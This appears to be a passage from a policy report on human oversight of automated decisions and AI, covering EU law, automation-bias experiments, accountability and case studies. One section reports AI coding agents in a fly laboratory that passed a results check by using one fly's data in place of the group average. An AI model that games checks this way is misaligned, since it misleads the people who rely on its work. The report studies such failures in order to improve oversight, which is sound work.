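Woods complained in 1985 about users who could only accept or reject a machine's answer, which is a form of trivial monitoring. The newer classification makes his complaint more precise, but it describes what a design permits, which may differ from what users do. A clerk who is free to change every decision but approves them all within seconds still counts as performing an endpoint action.

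### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing an online loan application is a standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

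Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could try to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on the article. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

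Two companies can also split the decision between them. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had supplied a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase anything that was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

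In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost every case. If the Court of Justice had ruled otherwise, the woman would have had very little protection, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the lender, which did decide, could not have explained the score. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

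In this report's terms, the judges treated the agency and the lender as a single unit of analysis, but they placed the duty on one company. They needed to suppose only that one company's output largely determined what the other would do, not that the two companies formed an agent.

The Court set no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank whose clerks depart from the score in one case out of ten presumably has a better argument than one whose clerks never do. If the clerks follow the score out of habit, the agency may count in law as making the decisions, however carefully the bank has written its procedures.

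A later case gave people more information to use when contesting a decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

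The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The member states seem to have had doubts too. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

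EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks on a final text could begin. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 wording of Article 22 of the GDPR remains the law.

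### Article 14 and the delayed duty to oversee

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the machine more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and its aim, as Kandikatla and Radeljić quote it, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As adopted, the article requires that the people assigned to this task be able to:

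- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

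A rejected borrower can use Article 22 of the GDPR to demand that a human look at her case. Article 14 of the AI Act gives her no such right, since it covers the overseer rather than the person the decision affects. Another part of the Act does entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

These duties do not yet apply. Most of them were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that entered into force a few days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

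The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement bodies. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux says that lawmakers have established that a human should reduce the risks but have not worked out how, and that an international standard on human oversight was also far from complete.

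The same regulation softened a general duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. It also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products where other safety laws already provide the same level of protection.

### What a named person can do

The best reason to involve a human is that the machine may lack an important fact. Suppose a credit agency has confused a woman with a neighbour of the same name who doesn't pay his bills. Her score may be calculated correctly from the wrong data, and further calculation won't reveal the mistake. A clerk who talks to her can discover it in five minutes and, with the right authority, stop the refusal of credit before she loses the flat she was hoping to buy.

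People also want someone who can answer for the result. In the same podcast, Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at the consultancy Accenture, says that people applying for a loan rely on a person having helped make the decision. A person can explain a refusal, hear an objection and admit a mistake. Current AI models can produce the same words, but that isn't enough to hold anyone to account, just as a contract that settles who pays for a crash isn't enough.

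These are good arguments for a right of appeal, but weaker ones for having someone check every decision as it is made. In an appeal, the borrower points to the error and brings evidence that the machine never had. A clerk who reviews three hundred applications in a day has only the information on the screen, much of which the machine has already used, and no indication of which four or five were decided wrongly. But appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong and have the time and confidence to complain.

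Adding a human checker can also do harm. Laux points out that people tend to trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova that suggests involving a human increases the use of AI but may make the results less accurate.

### How often checkers catch the errors

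Psychologists have studied automation bias in the laboratory since the 1990s. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had students watch gauges and respond to events in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases. The task was easy enough without the aid, so the aid itself seems to have made people less watchful.

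Experts also follow wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. That group had only five people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

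More recent trials have used language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average and the others 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21). All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the results suggest that the AI Act's requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias won't be enough by itself.

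The extra work of overriding a system may affect how well people check it as much as training does. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review labels suggested by an AI system. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. A bank that makes its clerks justify in writing every departure from the score, but not every decision to follow it, may discourage them from correcting the errors they are employed to catch.

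People may still do better with the machine than without it. The usual baseline for that question is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Humans with AI did considerably better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

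Results varied widely around the average. Where humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The people who knew about birds could apparently tell when to rely on the AI, while those judging reviews, who were barely better than chance on their own, could not.

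The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations tended to produce losses when people chose between fixed options, as a clerk with a credit score does. They looked more promising when people created something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks and the gain (*g* = 0.19) could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no clear difference. This raises doubts about Article 14, which relies on the overseer's ability to interpret the output.

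A checker can make a good machine's decisions worse. Suppose, for example, that the checker catches half of the machine's errors but also overturns 4 per cent of its correct decisions.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the checker misses | 25 | 100 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 38 | 32 |
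| Errors after checking | 63 | 132 |

The same person, working in the same way, prevents 68 errors with the weaker machine and adds 13 with the stronger one. As machines improve, a checker must be more reluctant to intervene to be useful, and a checker who hardly ever intervenes is hard to tell from one who isn't paying attention.

Recent medical trials have had mixed results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians with an AI system built to work through a case with them. Those who consulted it before forming their own view scored 85 per cent and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using ordinary reference material. Bean and colleagues got a much worse result with the general public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Language models given written medical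 scenarios identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. When 1,298 people used the same models to work out what was wrong in the scenarios, they identified one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Testing the models alone would have given a misleading idea of how well people perform with them, a problem Hollnagel and Woods had warned about in 1983.

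All of these trials used older models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so the overall accuracy figures are probably too low now. I think the findings on automation bias are more likely to still hold, because they concern what people do when a usually reliable source is wrong.

Judging the law by average accuracy alone would also be a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues are concerned with preventing harm rather than typical performance, and a checker who adds a few small errors might be worth having if she stops one disaster. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because disasters are too rare to show up in them. But the vigilance research provides no particular reason to expect people to do better when errors are rare and serious than when they are common.

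### The nearest human

It is easy to blame a human checker who misses something. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on a human who had little control over what the machine did. Her main cases are Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving a surprised crew to fly the aircraft by hand.

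Laux gives the example of two recent Boeing crashes. People blamed the pilots until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. His claim that the pilots had no chance is slightly too strong, because on the previous flight of one of the two aircraft, a crew met the same fault and managed to switch off the motor that was moving the tail. But Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots can hardly be blamed for failing to diagnose the problem in the few minutes before a crash.

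In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking and, some months earlier, had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

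This case is partly a moral crumple zone. The driver could have kept her eyes on the road, she knew that this was her job, and nobody else was in a position to do it that night. Some blame is therefore fair, and would be even if the machine had been badly designed. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, then removed the second person who might have noticed her looking away. Blaming her does not reduce the company's blame, because blame does not come in a fixed amount. The crumple zone criticism is strongest here when it concerns who escaped blame.

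Blaming a human checker for a wrong automated decision seems fair to the extent that she could have known it was wrong, had the time and authority to change it, and would not have been punished for doing so. A clerk who ignores a borrower's letter about mistaken identity meets all three conditions, but a clerk who has ninety seconds for each application and a manager who counts her overrides probably meets none.

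The GDPR and the AI Act impose their fines on organisations, not on the employee who checks the decision, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support. A bank that gave its clerk ninety seconds to check a decision would find it hard to argue that it had complied. But neither law prevents the bank from dismissing the clerk after a mistake, or from telling the borrower that the mistake was human error.

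## Overseeing the whole human-machine system, 2018 to 2026

System-level oversight tests and governs the whole arrangement of people, machines, procedures and institutions. If a bank clerk who has only ninety seconds to review each loan application misses mistakes, this oversight would cover the time limit as well as the clerk. Dismissing the clerk but keeping the limit would do little for the next borrower, because a new clerk would probably miss the same mistakes.

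An organisation has some choice about where to draw the boundary of that arrangement. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the line and the inspector as two separate things or as one system. Both descriptions are accurate, but Manheim and Homewood point out that the choice can affect how managers run the factory. A manager who tests the line and supervises the inspector separately might never find out how many faulty products reach the shops.

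### A benefits office under two rules

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. A program gives each claim a risk score and flags the high ones. It flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. A caseworker reviews all 650. She clears half of the honest claimants, mistakenly clears 16 of the fraudulent ones, and suspends payments to the remaining 389, of whom 245 did nothing wrong.

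An office could get these results and still satisfy a component-level rule. The caseworker is trained and has the authority to overrule the program. She did so in 40 per cent of the cases she saw, which looks like independent judgement.

A system-level test would compare the office's results with and without the program. Suppose staff had previously relied on tip-offs and suspended 100 people a month, 30 of them honest. The program would then help the office stop 74 more fraudulent claims a month but also lead it to suspend 215 more honest people. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the caseworker can't do it by reading each file more carefully. She also never sees the 40 fraudulent claims that the program missed. To find those, the office would have to investigate a random sample that included unflagged claims.

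| | Component-level rule | System-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the office tests | The accuracy of the score and the caseworker's training | The decisions that the office makes with the program, compared with those it makes without it |
| Who may stop it | The caseworker, one claim at a time | The caseworker for a single claim, and a named manager for the whole program |
| What the office logs | The score and the caseworker's decision | Also the time spent on each review, the results of appeals, and every change to the program or its threshold |
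| Who answers | The caseworker | The director for adopting the program, the manager for the workload, the supplier for faults it knew about, and the caseworker for careless reviews |

The system-level rule also allows remedies that no caseworker could order. The office could raise the threshold for flagging a claim, or keep paying flagged claimants until someone has spoken to them. With continued payment, honest people would no longer miss their rent because of a mistake, though neither the score nor the caseworker would be more accurate.

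### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments began asking for "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. They wanted people to keep control of decisions to kill, and so remain responsible for them, but they had no detailed account of what such control requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

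Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug may fail the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to processes that include machines, and cite Clark and Chalmers for the idea that a person's decisions can depend on things outside the head. This does not make the machine responsible, because both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions refer to human reasons and human understanding.

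The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond reliably to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Reliably means that its behaviour would have been suitably different if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A benefits program that flags frequent changes of address could make a similar mistake by treating a woman who had moved twice to escape a violent husband as a fraudster.

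The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

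One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group meets only one part of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if no one approves each action. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, by contrast, may control very little. Control also depends on the system's surroundings. For example, if self-driving cars deal badly with cyclists, engineers could keep the cars under control by giving them their own lanes.

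Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. Similarly, a benefits program could track a minister's wish to cut spending while treating claimants badly. The two conditions help to identify who is responsible for such a program, but claimants would also need other protections.

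### Evidence before adoption

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people and an algorithm work together before deploying the algorithm.

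Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail, because they make a poor algorithm look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it changes sentences for the better.

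After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the detectives should have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, since they chose to use the system.

Green proposes a review in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it wants to use the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. In the benefits office, a program could probably calculate a payment from a claimant's income with little supervision. A person should decide whether a claimant lied or misunderstood a form, and should see an algorithm's score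 only if research shows that it helps.

The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary volunteers, because such experiments are quick and cheap to run, and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

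In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's demand for evidence well. His survey also includes a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. That is a reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that all of them fail. The case for the second stage is weaker, because he offers little evidence that councils make good decisions about algorithms, and a council might approve a bad program because it saves money. Green admits that getting the public properly involved is still an open problem. But voters can at least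 remove a council, unlike a supplier.

### Designing for overseers who make mistakes

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies make similar assumptions about officials, which is why they have elections and courts. He thinks building distrust into institutions in this way can give people good reason to trust them.

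Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can affect a decision before the system produces it, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The caseworker is a first-degree overseer, while auditors and appeal officers are second-degree ones. He proposes six principles, which he intends mainly for public bodies:

- **Justification:** the office shows, preferably with test results, that its overseers can do the job.
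- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one careless or corrupt person to determine the result.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single overseeing body gets all the power, and such bodies can check one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
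- **Transparency:** the office publishes how oversight works and how well it performs, in terms that ordinary people can follow.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years may leave just as they begin to understand the program, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. Laux doubts this will make the judgements much more accurate, because two people are usually too few for their errors to cancel out, and he would add a third.

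Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. That seems right, since an auditor who can't expect repeat business has less reason to favor the client but doesn't become more skilled at statistics. His principles come from political theory and he doesn't test them on a working system, so an agency that adopted them would still need the kind of evidence Green asks for.

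### AI agents in a fly laboratory

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one request, which makes its work harder to inspect than a single output such as a risk score. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, uses fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine what overseeing such agents involves. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary research tasks. They ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions and talked to its members about what had gone wrong.

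In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

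Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The programming languages Python and MATLAB count from zero and one respectively, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick visual check was to plot the left and right front legs and see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This would expose a badly wrong analysis but not a one-frame shift, because the legs would still appear to alternate.

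Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight needs four things:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its steps as well as its results.
- **Control** over what it may do and which data and tools it may use.
- **Intervention** early enough to prevent serious harm.

They found that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention, such as pause buttons, and neglect knowledge and observation. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Showing people everything doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

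They therefore divide oversight between builders and the organisations that use agents. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it. Organisations should decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to repeat work or challenge its results, and should give those people time to do so.

The fieldwork doesn't show how often agents fail in these ways or whether the recommended changes would reduce the failures. The laboratory was also looking for failures, and most workplaces don't have time for that. But one case is enough to show that an agent can pass a check on its results while using the wrong method.

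The team also disagreed about how to test agents fairly. Detailed instructions might leave the agent little of the method to work out, and ordinary scientists would not write them anyway. A benefits office would face the same problem if it tested a program with its most experienced caseworkers and then gave it to all its caseworkers.

### A trial of a whole arrangement

Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In the standard screening, without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk.

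The arrangement with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the standard one, without increasing false alarms. Earlier results showed that it also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to the medical news service ecancer (2026).

The percentages count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings. Such cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Together, these figures imply that radiologists with AI found about 29 per cent more cancers at screening. This accounts for most of the rise in the detection rate, and the rest came from fewer cancers appearing between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the health benefit could be smaller than the increase in detection.

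The trial is still much better evidence about oversight than a test of the AI alone would have been, because it measured what happened when radiologists used the AI in real screening. It also helps put the laboratory findings in perspective. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made about a quarter of the AI suggestions wrong in their experiment on radiologists. If an AI system errs much less often, radiologists working with it can still do better than two radiologists without it, even if they are poor at catching its errors.

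For the same reason, the trial can't show how well the radiologists worked as a safeguard. The improvement could have come from the marks on the images, from the sorting, or from radiologists having more time for difficult cases. The results also don't show what would happen if a software update made the system worse, or whether radiologists who work with AI for ten years will lose some of their skill. A hospital would need to keep monitoring its results to find out. A trial also can't settle who should be accountable to a woman whose cancer the arrangement missed.

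### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

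Much of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline blames only AI, although the summary lists it as one of several causes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the military also ignored warnings.

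The AI system is Maven, which Palantir supplies to the American military. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a program can work as intended and still recommend the wrong building if its data are out of date.

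The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model Maven reportedly used at the time, had also said in June that a human makes the final decision. But he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Neither statement is direct evidence of how the strike was approved.

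Newsweek wrote on 26 November that the official findings were still unreleased. The military had opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been almost finished for months, but that the Pentagon would not publish it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Critics of the Vincennes inquiry could use its published timeline to dispute its conclusions, which nobody can yet do for Minab.

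Even if a person approved the target, an investigator would need to know what that person saw and how long they had to consider it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though several teams may have worked at once and analysts may have checked many of the targets beforehand.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explained tracking with the question of whether children are present at a target. A system meets the condition only if it would lead its users to believe that children are present when they are. If the reports about old images are accurate, the arrangement at Minab failed this condition, because an old image does not show what has happened to a building since it was taken. The person giving final approval could not have corrected that without newer information. The people responsible for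 updating the images or acting on the warnings might have been able to, and only an inquiry into the whole arrangement would be likely to identify them.

### Who is in charge

Spreading oversight across an organisation could leave nobody in charge. A claimant whose payments have stopped wants someone who can restart them, but a director, a manager and a supplier could each tell her that one of the others is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of programmers and commanders shows that this can happen even when everyone is sincere.

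An office can keep its caseworkers from becoming a moral crumple zone by giving each power to a named person and testing whether the arrangement works. The caseworker can restore a claimant's payments, and the manager can suspend the program. The director signs the decision to use the program after reading the test results and confirming that staff have enough time for their reviews. If the director signs without checking and caseworkers later approve hundreds of wrong payment suspensions in a hurry, the director is responsible, though any caseworker who ignored clear evidence in a file would still be at fault.

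Manheim and Homewood suggest that each method of supervision have a written record stating which risks it covers, what people are supposed to do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The conditions are easy to overlook. In their example, the safety plan for a self-driving car assumes that a passenger can take over, so it fails when the car carries only children.

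Signatures and records can become formalities too. A director with a 400-page report may approve it as carelessly as a clerk approves a credit score. Oversight would depend less on anyone's attention if limits were agreed in advance. For example, the office could investigate a random sample of 100 suspensions each month and pause the program if more than 40 turned out to be wrong. With the invented figures above, about 63 of the 100 would be wrong.

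Sampling is good at finding common mistakes but bad at finding rare ones. If an office thoroughly checked 3,000 decisions and found no catastrophic errors, it could be 95 per cent confident only that they occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 decisions. At 10,000 claims a month, there could still be nearly ten such errors a month. The office therefore has good reason to keep a caseworker who can stop a single decision, especially when a claimant reports that something has gone badly wrong.
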